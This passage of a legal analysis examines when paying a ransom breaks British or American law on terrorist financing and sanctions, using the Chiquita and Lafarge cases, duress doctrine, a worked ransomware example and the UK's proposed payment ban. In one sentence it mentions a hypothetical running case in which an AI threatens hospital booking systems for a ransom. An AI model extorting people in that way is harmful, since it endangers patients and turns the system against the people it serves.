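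The payer can also treat silence as consent and go ahead if the officer does not refuse within seven working days, starting on the first working day after the disclosure. For a disclosure made on Monday 5 October 2026, the period runs from Tuesday 6 October to the end of Wednesday 14 October. If the officer does refuse, the Act sets no date on which the refusal lapses.

Kidnappers often set shorter deadlines than this, and the Act gives some protection to people who pay first. Section 21ZB protects someone who reports a payment afterwards if they had a reasonable excuse for not reporting it earlier and made the report on their own initiative and as soon as they reasonably could. They lose this protection if an officer tells them to stop and they carry on. Section 21ZC also protects someone who intended to report the payment but had a reasonable excuse for not doing so.

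The wording of these provisions doesn't fit ransoms well. The payer has to report a suspicion that the money is "terrorist property", which section 14 defines partly as money *likely* to be used for terrorism, but the offence requires only a suspicion that the money *may* be used that way. A payer who thinks the risk is real but small could therefore be guilty of the offence and, strictly speaking, have nothing to disclose. A court would probably read the scheme generously, since its purpose is to encourage people to come forward, but a cautious payer would report a suspicion that the money is likely to be used for terrorism.

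The NCA would probably seldom consent to a ransom. The British government refuses to make concessions to terrorist hostage-takers, and an officer who consented would be allowing a payment that ministers condemn. Consent under these sections also doesn't lift sanctions, so a payment that sanctions prohibit would need a separate licence.

Professionals who deal with the payer may have to report the payment. Under section 19, anyone who comes to believe or suspect through their work that another person has committed one of the funding offences must tell the police as soon as reasonably practicable, or face up to five years in prison. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and lawyers do not have to disclose what they learn in privileged circumstances. Section 21A imposes a stricter duty on banks and other regulated businesses, which can commit an offence by failing to report something they had reasonable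 grounds to suspect, even if they did not suspect it. A bank may therefore report a family that pays a ransom without telling anyone.

### Material support in American law

Federal law in the US has three main offences of funding terrorism, all in title 18 of the United States Code.

- Section 2339A forbids giving "material support or resources" to anyone while knowing or intending that they will be used to prepare or carry out one of a list of violent crimes. The usual maximum sentence is 15 years.
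- Section 2339B forbids knowingly giving material support to a foreign terrorist organisation, which means a group that the Secretary of State has formally designated. The payer must know either that the group is designated or that it engages in terrorism. The maximum is 20 years, or life if someone dies as a result.
- Section 2339C forbids wilfully providing or collecting funds with the intention or knowledge that they will pay for certain attacks, including attacks on civilians meant to intimidate a population or coerce a government. The maximum is again 20 years.

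"Material support" includes money and almost any other property or service, with exceptions for medicine and religious materials. There is no exception for ransoms.

Section 2339B is the greatest danger to a ransom payer, because the prosecutor need not prove that the payer wanted to help the group or knew how it would spend the money. In *Holder v Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court upheld the section even as applied to people who wanted to teach designated groups how to resolve disputes peacefully. One of its reasons, which obviously applies to cash too, was that help of any kind frees a group's other resources for violence.

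American law is nonetheless more lenient than British law towards a payer who honestly misjudges the kidnappers, like the family in the earlier example that took jihadists for bandits. Section 2339B requires actual knowledge (or deliberate blindness, which courts treat as knowledge), so a payer who merely should have realised that a caller belonged to ISIS has not committed the offence.

An American payer has no equivalent of the seven-day procedure. The Secretary of State, with the Attorney General's agreement, can approve providing a designated group with training, personnel or expert advice, but not money.

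### Families who pay

In 2014, ISIS murdered several American hostages, including the journalist James Foley. His mother later said officials had repeatedly warned the family that they could be prosecuted for raising a ransom. Several European governments had reportedly paid to free their own citizens, some of whom had been held with Foley.

President Obama ordered a review, which led to Presidential Policy Directive 30 (PPD-30) in June 2015. The directive kept the policy that the US government makes no concessions, including ransoms, prisoner releases and policy changes, to people who hold Americans hostage. It clarified that officials may still talk to hostage-takers, and may help a family that is doing so, in order to keep the hostage safe. The government also set up a "fusion cell" at the FBI to coordinate hostage cases across agencies.

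On the day the White House released PPD-30, the Justice Department said that it had never used the material-support law to prosecute a hostage's relatives or friends for paying a ransom, and that it did not want to add to their suffering by suggesting that it might.

This is reassuring, but it isn't immunity, because the statute did not change and a later Attorney General could take a different view. The statement was also about relatives and friends, so neither an employer that paid for a kidnapped engineer nor a bank that moved the money could safely rely on it. A family may therefore be safe from prosecution in practice but unable to find anyone who will help it pay.

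### What the Security Council asked for

In January 2014, the United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2133, which Britain had proposed. The resolution calls on member states to prevent terrorists from benefiting "directly or indirectly" from ransoms or political concessions, and to secure the safe release of hostages. These aims can conflict, and the resolution gives no guidance for cases where paying is the only way to get a hostage back. It also calls on states to encourage companies to follow good practice for dealing with terrorist kidnappings without paying.

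Resolution 2133 is addressed to states, so a family or company that pays a ransom cannot break it. Its legal force on states is also limited, because it uses "calls upon", the Council's usual wording for urging action, rather than "decides", its wording for obligations. The binding obligation comes from Resolution 1373, adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which requires every state to criminalise wilfully providing funds for terrorism. It affects private payers only through national laws such as the Terrorism Act.

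### Chiquita

Two companies have pleaded guilty in the US after paying armed groups that threatened them or controlled the area where they worked. These cases are the best evidence of how American prosecutors treat a payer who claims to be a victim, although neither involved a hostage ransom.

The banana company Chiquita had plantations in two regions of Colombia where the AUC, a right-wing paramilitary group, was active. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chiquita Brands International Pleads Guilty to Making Payments to a Designated Terrorist* (2007) describes a 1997 meeting at which the group's leader, Carlos Castaño, implied that staff and property would be harmed unless Chiquita's Colombian subsidiary paid. The subsidiary then paid nearly every month until February 2004, making more than 100 payments worth over $1.7 million in total. Chiquita recorded them as "security" costs, although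 it never received any security services.

These payments became a federal crime once the US designated the AUC as a terrorist organisation in September and October 2001. Chiquita made 50 more, totalling over $825,000. In February 2003, its outside lawyers told it emphatically to stop. That April it reported itself to the Justice Department, whose officials said the payments were illegal but acknowledged that whether to continue was a complicated question. Chiquita made 20 of the 50 payments after that.

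According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2007), Chiquita admitted to transactions with a "specially-designated global terrorist", an offence under sanctions law. The charge was not material support. Chiquita agreed to a $25 million fine and five years' probation. The maximum fine was $98.8 million, twice the profit the company had made from its Colombian bananas after the designation.

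Chiquita always maintained that it was a victim of extortion. "The threats were very real," a spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Chiquita fined for Colombia payments*, adding that employees had been killed. No criminal court ruled on this argument, because Chiquita pleaded guilty and so gave up its right to a trial. But the argument might have failed. According to notes of their advice, which the prosecutors published, Chiquita's lawyers warned that a duress defense "can wear out through repetition" and that the company had made a business decision "to stay in harm's way".

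The threat might have excused the first payment, when the subsidiary had little time to think, but it could hardly excuse the hundredth, because by then Chiquita had had six years to sell its plantations and leave. It sold them in June 2004. In a civil case twenty years later, a Florida jury heard the company's claim of duress but still ordered it to pay $38.3 million to the families of eight men killed by the AUC.

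### Lafarge

The French cement maker Lafarge had a weaker claim to be a victim. It had spent about $680 million on a plant in northern Syria that opened shortly before the civil war. In October 2022 the company and its Syrian subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiring to provide material support to ISIS and the al-Nusrah Front, another jihadist group. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Lafarge Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Provide Material Support to Foreign Terrorist* calls this the department's first prosecution of a corporation for that offence.

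Between August 2013 and October 2014, Lafarge and its subsidiary paid the two groups about $5.92 million and paid intermediaries a further $1.11 million. Some of the money bought safe passage for workers and suppliers through checkpoints, which resembles ordinary extortion. The rest is harder to explain as extortion, because the subsidiary agreed to pay ISIS 750 Syrian pounds for every ton of cement it sold and expected the group to block or tax cheaper cement from Turkey in return. One executive wrote that the company was ready to share the "cake". Executives used false invoices and a backdated contract to hide the arrangement.

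The penalty was $777.78 million, including a $90.78 million fine and $687 million in forfeiture. This was about 130 times what the groups had received and 11 times the plant's sales during the period.

Lafarge then stood trial in France, and on 13 April 2026 the Paris Criminal Court convicted the company and eight individuals of financing terrorism. Lafarge was the first company convicted of this offence in France. The presiding judge spoke of a "genuine commercial partnership" with ISIS, according to Daily Sabah's *Eight former Lafarge execs guilty of financing terrorism in Syria* (2026). The court fined Lafarge €1.125 million, the maximum, for the financing offence. Lafarge and four former executives share a further €4.57 million fine for breaching sanctions. The former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, received six years in prison and his deputy, Christian Herrault, five.

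The law firm Gide's *Jugement Lafarge* explains the court's reasoning. The defendants had argued that the armed groups were running a protection racket. The court answered that Lafarge controlled its subsidiary and could have left Syria. It also held that a payer need not share the terrorists' aims, and the group need not be on any international list, as long as the payer knows what kind of organisation is getting the money. Gide objects that this definition reduces the mental element of the offence to nothing. That seems overstated, since the court still required knowledge, which is more than an English prosecutor would have to prove.

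All the defendants have appealed, so these findings may be overturned. Bamba's *Syrie : verdict attendu le 19 mai sur la remise en liberté* (2026) reports that the new trial is unlikely to begin before 2027. Lafont denies having known about the payments. Boursorama's *Financement du terrorisme* (2026) reports that an appeal court has since released him and Herrault on bail.

### When duress excuses the payer

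Chiquita and Lafarge could have avoided paying by closing a business. A hostage's family has no comparable alternative and usually pays only once, so its claim of duress is much stronger.

The House of Lords set out the modern English rules on duress in *R v Hasan* (2005). The defendant must have acted because of a threat to kill or seriously injure them, a close relative or someone for whose safety they reasonably felt responsible. Their belief in the threat must have been reasonable, and a person of ordinary courage must have been likely to give in too. The defence fails if they could reasonably have avoided committing the crime, or if they chose to associate with criminals who might foreseeably pressure them. Once there is some evidence of duress, the prosecution must disprove it. The defence is not available for murder, but nothing excludes it for the terrorist funding offences.

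A family that pays ISIS to spare a hostage easily meets most of these conditions, but it is less clear whether the family had a reasonable alternative. Lord Bingham thought that a defendant who did not expect the threat to be carried out almost immediately would usually have had time to do something else, such as go to the police. Kidnappers may negotiate for months, so his view counts against the family. But British police cannot rescue a hostage held in Syria, and it would be odd to count calling them as a reasonable alternative.

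The consent procedure complicates a defence of duress. A prosecutor could fairly ask why a family that had weeks to act did not contact the NCA. If the family asked for consent and an officer refused, it could say that it had tried the lawful route and had no option left but to pay. But it would have paid after an official expressly told it not to, and a court might be reluctant to let duress override a decision that Parliament gave to the authorities. No reported English case appears to settle the point.

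American courts apply similar conditions but usually require the defendant to prove that they were met. In *Dixon v United States* (2006), a woman who had bought guns illegally said that her boyfriend had threatened to kill her or hurt her daughters if she did not buy them. The US Supreme Court held that she had to prove duress on the balance of probabilities. A ransom payer who claimed duress in a federal court would probably have to do the same.

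The defence of duress is even narrower for a company. Threats to its property or profits do not count, however ruinous, and it is uncertain whether a company can plead duress at all. A manager who paid to stop gunmen from killing staff would have a better case than the company, at least for the first payment.

Families in the UK have another safeguard, because prosecutors need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions or, in many cases with a foreign element, the Attorney General before they can bring these charges. A senior lawyer therefore has to decide that putting a hostage's parents on trial is in the public interest. As in the US, prosecutors' restraint probably protects families better than a duress defence would, but families can't be sure of it when they decide whether to pay.

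## When do sanctions forbid a ransom payment?

Sanctions forbid a ransom if any of it goes, directly or indirectly, to a person or group that the government has put on a sanctions list. The ban applies whatever the recipient will do with the money, so it can cover a gang that hacks purely for profit as well as a terrorist group. The payer's state of mind matters less than it does for the terrorist funding offences. In the UK and the US, a regulator can fine a victim who had no idea that the anonymous hacker demanding money was on the list.

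### How a sanctions list works

Ministers or officials "designate" people by name, without a trial. Under the British rules for hackers, *The Cyber (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2020*, the Secretary of State needs reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has been involved in harmful cyber activity, or is associated with a person who has. Since April 2025, the minister has also been able to use an urgent procedure to designate someone who is already under similar American, EU, Australian or Canadian sanctions. An urgent designation lasts for 56 days unless the minister renews it. Paying a gang may therefore become unlawful from one day to the next.

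After a designation, nobody in the UK and no British citizen or company abroad may make funds available to the designated person or to any company that person owns or controls. American law works similarly, through the Treasury's list of "Specially Designated Nationals", and also restricts dealings with whole countries such as Iran and North Korea.

Both systems also cover people who aren't hackers. In April 2010, for example, the US sanctioned two alleged leaders of Somali pirates, which worried shipowners who might have to pay them ransoms.

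The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs the American sanctions list. It has listed the developer of Cryptolocker, which infected more than 234,000 computers, and the North Korean Lazarus Group, which it linked to the WannaCry attack of 2017. In 2019 it added Evil Corp, a Russian gang that had stolen more than $100 million through malware. OFAC also lists businesses and people that serve such gangs. In September 2021 it listed SUEX, which Debevoise's *Improved cybersecurity can mitigate sanctions* (2021) identifies as the first virtual currency exchange to be sanctioned. Mondaq's *OFAC Targets Cybercrime Enablers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans* reports that in July 2026 OFAC added a company that sold internet connections to ransomware gangs and a man accused of disguising their malware.

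### Why a victim may not know whom it is paying

A ransomware victim usually has an anonymous email address, a ransom note and a cryptocurrency wallet address. Analysts can compare the malware with earlier attacks and trace past payments through the wallet. These methods often point to a particular gang but seldom prove who controls the wallet.

The name of the malware does not always show who is being paid, because developers rent ransomware out to other criminals. The UK, the US and Australia listed Dmitry Khoroshev in May 2024 as the leader of LockBit, one of the largest of these rental businesses. American prosecutors allege that he typically took 20% of each ransom. So a victim who paid an unlisted hacker using LockBit could have made funds available to Khoroshev indirectly.

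Gangs also change their names to avoid sanctions. After the US sanctioned Evil Corp, hackers linked to it used several new brands of ransomware, and the security firm Mandiant concluded in 2022 that some had switched to LockBit to hide who they were.

A bank can miss a person on the sanctions list even when it has his passport. *OFSI Fines The Bank Of Scotland For Sanctions Breach* (Ruck, 2026) describes how a former Russian politician opened an account with a British passport that spelled his name slightly differently from the list. The automatic check didn't recognise him, and a member of staff then misread a separate warning. The bank processed 24 payments totalling more than £77,000 and was fined £160,000. A ransomware victim has no name to check, and *Ransoms and Sanctions and Fines (oh my!)*, by the law firm RPC, points out that a hacker is "anonymous by design", which makes it especially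 hard to establish who owns or controls the payee.

### The American advisory of 2021

OFAC's *Updated Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* (2021) explains how the agency applies sanctions to ransoms. It replaced a version from October 2020 and still appears to be current. The law is in the sanctions statutes and regulations on which the advisory is based, not in the advisory itself.

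Civil liability under those statutes is strict, so OFAC can penalise a payer who neither knew nor had reason to know that the payee was on the list. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the payment or just under $400,000, whichever is greater. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, with a maximum of 20 years in prison, but they must prove that the payer broke the law wilfully.

The same rules apply to those who help the victim pay. OFAC mentions banks, cyber insurers, and the firms that investigate attacks and negotiate with hackers. An American also can't help a foreign company make a payment that would be illegal for the American to make. A foreign company breaks the law if it causes an American to breach sanctions, for example by sending a ransom through a bank in New York.

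OFAC can license a payment that would otherwise be illegal, but it reviews applications for ransomware payments with "a presumption of denial". It reasons that ransoms fund further attacks and may help hostile states, and that paying does not guarantee that victims recover their data.

What OFAC offers victims instead is leniency, in return for three kinds of behaviour:

- They report the attack to law enforcement or another relevant agency as soon as possible. OFAC treats a full report to the FBI, for example, as a voluntary disclosure of any sanctions breach that later comes to light.
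- They cooperate during and after the attack, including by handing over the ransom demand and payment instructions.
- They had good security beforehand, such as offline backups, staff training and a plan for responding to attacks.

OFAC is "more likely" to close such a case with a private letter. Business Insurance's *Treasury issues updated guidance on ransomware payments* describes the 2021 advisory as essentially the same as the earlier one except for a new section on cooperation. The credit for security will help fewer victims than it seems to, because a company with good offline backups has less reason to pay. The credit matters more when hackers have stolen data, since a backup can't stop them from publishing it.

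### The British rules

The UK separates criminal from civil liability more sharply. Under regulation 12 of *The Cyber (Sanctions) (EU Exit) Regulations 2020*, making funds available to a designated person is a crime only if the payer knows or has "reasonable cause to suspect" that they are doing so. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison.

A court would probably read "reasonable cause to suspect" objectively, as the Supreme Court did in the case of Sally Lane and John Letts. But a payer breaches regulation 12 only if the money actually becomes available to a designated person, whereas they can commit the terrorist funding offence even if the money only might reach terrorists.

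The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of the British Treasury, can impose a civil penalty on a payer who had no reason to suspect that a payment breached sanctions. Before 15 June 2022, it had to show that the payer knew or had reasonable cause to suspect a breach. It now has to show only that the breach probably happened. According to OFSI's *Financial sanctions enforcement and monetary penalties guidance*, the maximum penalty is £1 million or half the value of the payment, whichever is greater. OFSI can also fine a director or manager who agreed to the payment or whose neglect led to it.

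OFSI plans to double both limits, to £2 million or the full value of the payment. Baker McKenzie's *UK Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation expands enforcement powers* notes that this needs an Act of Parliament.

OFSI's *Financial sanctions guidance for ransomware* (2024) describes a policy much like OFAC's. A victim who promptly reports the attack, cooperates with the police and discloses any payment made to a designated person is more likely to avoid a fine, and the NCA is "very unlikely" to open a criminal investigation into that victim or anyone who helped with the payment. Neither body promises immunity, and independent prosecutors make the final decision on whether to prosecute.

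OFSI does not tell victims what checks to make before paying. It suggests trying to restore the data from backups, so that they don't have to consider paying. According to OFSI, the UK Sanctions List has been the only official source of British designations since 28 January 2026, so victims have fewer places to look.

### A £2 million demand

Suppose hackers lock the production systems of a British manufacturer and demand £2 million in bitcoin within five days. The firm would buy the bitcoin through an American exchange, so it has to consider both British and American law. An analyst traces the wallet and reports a 30% chance that it belongs to a gang on both countries' sanctions lists and a 70% chance that it belongs to criminals on neither. The firm can pay, apply for a licence or refuse.

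If it pays, the legal result depends on a fact that it doesn't yet know.

| | The gang owns the wallet (30%) | Unlisted criminals own it (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| UK civil penalty | Up to £1 million | None |
| UK sanctions offence | Probably, because the analyst's report gave the firm reasonable cause to suspect | No |
| US civil penalty | Up to about $5.2 million | None |
| US sanctions offence | Only if the firm acted wilfully | No |

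OFSI could not fine the firm on the analyst's report alone, because it has to think it more likely than not that the payee was a designated person. But better evidence may appear later. For example, when the NCA and its partners seized LockBit's servers in February 2024, they obtained records of the gang's dealings with its victims. The US government has ten years to bring a sanctions case, so the firm might not find out for years whether it broke the law.

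For the criminal offence, a 30% chance probably gives the firm reasonable cause to suspect, since suspicion requires only a more than fanciful possibility. If the firm had not hired the analyst, it might have had a defence to the criminal charge but not to a civil penalty, so the civil rules remove most of the advantage of not investigating.

Suppose the gang did own the wallet, and the firm reported everything promptly. OFSI would rate the severity of the breach and the firm's conduct. The prompt report would count in the firm's favour, but paying despite a warning would count against it. If OFSI rated the severity as medium and the conduct as neutral, its guidelines would suggest a starting penalty of up to 75% of the maximum, or £750,000. It could then take off 30% for disclosure and cooperation and 20% for settling early. It adds these discounts together, so the penalty would halve to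 £375,000. If OFSI also allowed the firm to investigate itself and submit a full account, a further 20% discount could bring the penalty down to £225,000. If OFSI instead rated the firm's conduct as mitigating, it would likely publish a finding without imposing a fine.

The range of possible penalties is wider in the United States. The ransom is worth about $2.6 million, so the maximum penalty is about $5.2 million. If the payer disclosed the breach, the starting point under OFAC's penalty guidelines is less than $200,000 in an ordinary case and half the maximum, about $2.6 million, in an "egregious" one. Paying after a specific warning might well make the case egregious.

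Applying for a licence is unlikely to help. OFSI can issue one only for purposes listed in the regulations, and most of these, such as paying the designated person's rent or legal fees, have nothing to do with ransoms. The best fit is a licence "to deal with an extraordinary situation", but OFSI considers ransomware payments unlikely to be suitable for any licence. A decision also typically takes weeks or months, according to the lawyers Pinsent Masons, and the hackers have given the firm five days. If OFSI doesn't reply in time, the firm can't treat its silence as permission, although the NCA's silence can count as consent under the Terrorism Act. In the US, the firm would face the presumption of denial. If it paid after being refused a licence, it could hardly claim that it had suspected nothing.

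A British official can also allow a payment under regulation 19, which exempts any act that a Crown servant has decided is in the interests of national security or of preventing or detecting serious crime. The police might use this exemption to let a ransom go through so that they could trace it. The firm can cooperate with such a plan but can't insist on one.

The firm breaches neither country's sanctions by refusing to pay, but it may lose weeks of production and may still have to report a leak of personal data to the Information Commissioner. Reporting the attack is still useful because the authorities sometimes have another way to unlock the files.

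The possible fines might not persuade the firm to refuse. Even if OFSI always discovered the truth and always imposed the maximum, a 30% chance of a £1 million penalty would add an average of £300,000 to the cost of a £2 million ransom. A long shutdown could cost far more. The criminal risk to directors is a stronger deterrent. The exchange, the bank and the insurer might also refuse to take part, since each would risk a penalty to help a customer.

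The firm couldn't safely avoid these problems by routing the money through a foreign subsidiary, because in the UK it is a crime to intentionally take part in an activity knowing that its purpose or effect is to get round the sanctions.

### The enforcement record

No regulator in either country appears to have publicly penalised a ransomware victim for paying a listed hacker. Some victims may still have breached sanctions, and regulators may have dealt with the breaches they know about privately, because both OFAC and OFSI often close cases with private letters. Regulators may also be unable to prove who received the money.

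The closest American precedent is Chiquita's guilty plea to a sanctions offence. But Chiquita knew whom it was paying and ignored its lawyers' advice to stop. A company that made one payment to an anonymous hacker would be in a much better position.

OFSI's penalties in 2026 concerned ordinary business, mostly with Russians, but they show how strictly it applies the rules:

- In March it fined an Irish subsidiary of Apple £390,000 for two payments to a Russian app developer whose new owner had just come under sanctions. Mondaq's *OFSI Imposes £390,000 Penalty On Apple Subsidiary For Russian Sanctions Breaches* notes that OFSI claimed jurisdiction because the subsidiary had used a British bank account.
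- In May it fined a bank for a similar breach. The bank had checked the recipient, but the data it bought from a screening company did not include the recipient's owner. Mondaq's *A New Era Of Enforcement In UK Sanctions* reports that OFSI found no evidence of intent, knowledge or suspicion in either this case or Apple's.
- In June it fined the travel technology company Sabre £1 million in its first case about circumvention. According to Mondaq's *Travel Technology Company Fined GBP1 Million For Breaches Of UK Financial Sanctions*, Sabre had kept serving a sanctioned Russian airline, and had tried to get round its British bank by having the airline send a $200 test payment to an American one.
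- In August it fined Citibank's London branch £4.7 million. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) attributes many of the breaches to weak systems and staff errors.

The penalties for Apple and the unnamed bank matter most to ransom payers, because they show that OFSI will fine a company for an honest mistake. The comparison is limited, though, because large companies choose their customers and can pay for better checks, whereas a ransomware victim did not choose to deal with the hacker. HSF Kramer's *OFSI imposes monetary penalty for breach of financial sanctions* reports that OFSI has said it is ready to pursue offences involving cryptocurrency, so it may also pursue ransoms paid in bitcoin.

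### Does the threat of liability drive payments into secrecy?

Critics argue that sanctions give victims a reason to hide ransom payments. Reporting a payment gives the regulator evidence it might otherwise never find, and under strict liability an innocent mistake is no defence. If victims stay silent, the police lose information that could help them catch the gang or warn its next target. Northage (2023), a lawyer at Walker Morris, described British authorities as increasingly worried about unreported ransomware attacks.

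The authorities reply that they have made reporting a payment safer than hiding it. A victim who reports will probably receive a private letter or face no action, while one who hides the payment loses that protection and may still be found out. Victims who report also get practical help and occasionally recover some of the money.

This reply is convincing for a victim with no reason to suspect a link to sanctions, who has committed no crime in either country and risks little by reporting. It is less convincing for payers like the manufacturer with the 30% warning, whom the authorities most need to hear from. By reporting, the manufacturer would give prosecutors the document showing that it had reasonable cause to suspect a link, and it would get in return only the NCA's statement that an investigation is "very unlikely".

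OFSI's practice has also made disclosure less attractive. The Bank of Scotland received a 50% discount for disclosing its breach, but under the rules that took effect in February 2026, the maximum discount for disclosure and cooperation is 30%. In the cases of Apple and the unnamed bank, about three years passed between the disclosure and the penalty, so a company that discloses a breach may face a long period of uncertainty.

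The British government now plans to require reporting as well as reward it. In December 2026 it announced, in the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, that it would require medium and large businesses to report ransomware attacks and ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. It said just over 300 businesses had reported attacks voluntarily in the past year. CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules* adds that companies would have 72 hours to report an attack and would have to tell the authorities if they paid.

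A legal duty to report ransom payments would make silence riskier for companies that now stay quiet to avoid embarrassment. It would do less to persuade a company that believes it has already committed a sanctions offence, since reporting the payment could expose it to a more serious charge than failing to report. The government could reduce this problem by guaranteeing not to prosecute a victim on the basis of a prompt and complete report. That would weaken the threat of prosecution, but only slightly if the NCA almost never investigates such victims anyway.

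## Who is banned from paying ransomware gangs, and who must report a payment?

Unlike sanctions, which restrict a ransom because of who receives it, a newer group of laws depends on who pays. North Carolina and Florida forbid their public bodies from paying ransomware gangs, and Australia requires larger businesses to report any payment within 72 hours. UK ministers announced a ban and a reporting duty on 3 December 2026, but neither was law at that point. Until Parliament acts, a British power company commits no offence merely by paying a gang that is not on a sanctions list. A hospital that pays probably breaks government policy, but not a statute.

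### The British proposals

The British plans began with a public consultation from 14 January to 8 April 2025. The Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025), published that July, describes three measures.

- **A ban on paying.** This would cover all public bodies, including local councils, and the owners and operators of regulated critical national infrastructure.
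- **Notice before payment.** Any other victim that wanted to pay would have to tell the government first. Officials would offer guidance and could block a payment that might break the law on sanctions or terrorist financing. If they didn't block it, the victim would decide whether to go ahead.
- **Reporting.** Victims would have to report an attack within 72 hours and send a fuller account within 28 days, whether or not they paid.

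The consultation drew 273 responses. The Home Office calculated its percentages from the 233 that followed the survey format. Respondents chose to take part, so the percentages do not measure public opinion.

Of those who answered, 72% supported the ban and 23% opposed it. Respondents from the public sector and critical infrastructure were more likely to support it (82%) than the rest (69%), even though it would stop them from paying. This may be because many public bodies already had a policy against paying.

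About 47% of respondents wanted every victim outside the ban to have to notify officials before paying, and 44% did not. Almost two thirds of individuals supported the idea, but only 36% of organisations did. Respondents also asked how long officials would take to decide, which matters a great deal when an attacker has set a deadline of a few days.

Compulsory reporting was more popular, with 63% wanting it for all organisations and individuals, while 41% supported keeping the voluntary system. Three quarters thought 72 hours was a reasonable deadline, though some of the others suggested five to seven days.

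In July 2025 the government said it would continue to develop all three measures.

### The announcement of December 2026

More than a year later, the Cabinet Office announced the ban and the reporting duty. The ban would cover hospitals, schools, councils and other public bodies, along with infrastructure such as power stations and transport hubs. The announcement did not define the "medium" size at which a business would have to report attacks. Smaller firms could report voluntarily, and would share £90 million of support to improve their security and recover from attacks.

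*UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) describes a written statement to Parliament by the security minister, Dan Jarvis. Under the statement, the 72-hour reporting clock starts when a business discovers an attack. The Home Office had described it as starting at the attack itself. The new wording is more lenient to victims, since hackers can spend weeks inside a network before anyone notices them.

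The government intends to put both measures into a National Security Bill, which Martin calls "forthcoming". Jarvis was also due to present them the following week in a National Cyber Action Plan. That plan was already late, because in April he had promised it for the summer, in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine notes that the announcement gave no timetable for the ban or details of enforcement. Parliament could still change the measures, and they will not be binding until it passes the Bill and the relevant parts come into force.

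Press coverage has disagreed about whether the ban was in the King's Speech of May 2026, the list of planned laws the monarch reads out at the opening of Parliament. The Cabinet Office says the measures will go into the Bill "announced during the King's Speech". Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might*, an opinion article from earlier in the year, calls the ban's omission "striking".

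The King announced the National Security Bill, which is now supposed to contain the ban on ransomware payments, but he did not announce the ban itself. The Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) presents the Bill as a response to the 2024 attack in Southport and does not mention ransomware. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reported the same day that the Bill would also update the law on hacking and create a new order to control the behaviour of cyber criminals.

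No general rule requires private firms to tell the government before they pay, and the plan announced in December would not introduce one. Confusion arose because the government supported the idea for some time. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Warfare* still listed it alongside the ban and the reporting duty. But Martin found no mention of it in the December announcement or the written statement, and reports that victims will have to disclose a payment only after making it. The government did not say that it had dropped the idea for good.

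Dropping the requirement to give notice before paying would remove a chance for officials to warn a firm that the payee is on a sanctions list. A report made afterwards may help the police trace the payment, but it can't prevent the breach of sanctions. However, the requirement would have made a firm that was losing money every day wait for an answer, and the hackers might not have waited.

### What counts as a ransomware payment?

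In 2025 the Home Office described the banned act as "a payment to a threat actor in the event of a ransomware attack", but the government had not published a legal definition when it announced the ban. A "threat actor" is whoever is behind an attack. The Cabinet Office describes ransomware as malicious software used to "encrypt or steal" data.

That description is broad enough to cover data-only extortion, in which a gang threatens to publish stolen data without locking any system. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that the ban will apply to such extortion.

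The Bill needs to say explicitly that the ban covers payments to keep stolen data private, because other official definitions of ransomware are narrower. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on hacking, has defined ransomware as malware that makes data or systems "unusable" until the victim pays. Under that wording, a council would be banned from paying to get its computers working again but could still pay a gang not to publish stolen child-protection files.

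Even the Cabinet Office's description may not cover a thief who logs in with a stolen password and copies files without installing malicious software. A payment to that thief might fall outside the ban unless the Bill defines banned payments by the threat made instead of the software used.

None of these descriptions requires the attacker to be a person. Both departments often refer to "criminals" when explaining why they want a ban, but not when defining what it would cover.

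It is also unclear how far the ban would reach beyond the victim. Some respondents to the consultation worried that a company could arrange for a foreign affiliate to pay. In variant 3 of the running case, an AI threatens hospital booking systems and the developer decides whether to pay. The ban would cover the hospitals, but it might not cover the developer unless the government had classed the developer as critical infrastructure.

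Outsiders may not be able to check that classification. According to BBC News, which Martin quotes, the government will tell organisations that they count as critical infrastructure but will not publish a full list, for security reasons. Banks and negotiators would then have to rely on clients to say whether they are allowed to pay. Banks had already told the Home Office that they were concerned about their liability for processing illegal payments, and the Home Office said it was looking into the problem.

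### Penalties and threats to life

Organisations that break the ban will face penalties including fines, according to the BBC report that Help Net Security cites. The Cabinet Office's announcement does not specify any amounts, whether paying would be a crime, or whether managers could be personally liable.

In the consultation, 44% of respondents thought civil penalties were appropriate and 31% thought criminal penalties were (they could choose both). Some wanted to reserve criminal penalties for people who deliberately broke the ban. Others opposed any penalty, arguing that it would punish the victim of a crime and encourage organisations to hide attacks.

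Respondents were almost evenly split over exceptions, with 43% in favour and 40% against. Those in favour mostly cited threats to life, critical services or national security. One suggested allowing a payment only if nothing else could prevent a catastrophe and someone senior had approved it. The government noted the disagreement in 2025 but did not resolve it. In December 2026 the Cabinet Office called the ban on infrastructure operators "outright" and did not mention exceptions.

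Hospitals have the most to lose from a ban without exceptions. Suppose a gang disables the system that tells intensive-care nurses which drugs to give. The hospital can rebuild it from backups in two weeks, or pay today for a decryption key that will probably work. Under such a ban, the managers must either break the law or leave patients at greater risk for those two weeks.

If paying were a crime, a manager could plead duress, because the lives of people in the hospital's care are in danger. If Parliament chose a civil fine instead, that criminal defence probably would not apply. The milder penalty could therefore leave a well-meaning manager with less of a defence, unless the Bill or the regulator made allowances.

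An exception for threats to life could cover most serious attacks on hospitals, which are among the attacks the ban is supposed to deter. Requiring a minister to approve each payment would keep the exception narrow, but the minister would have to make a very hard decision at short notice.

### Existing policy and the international pledge

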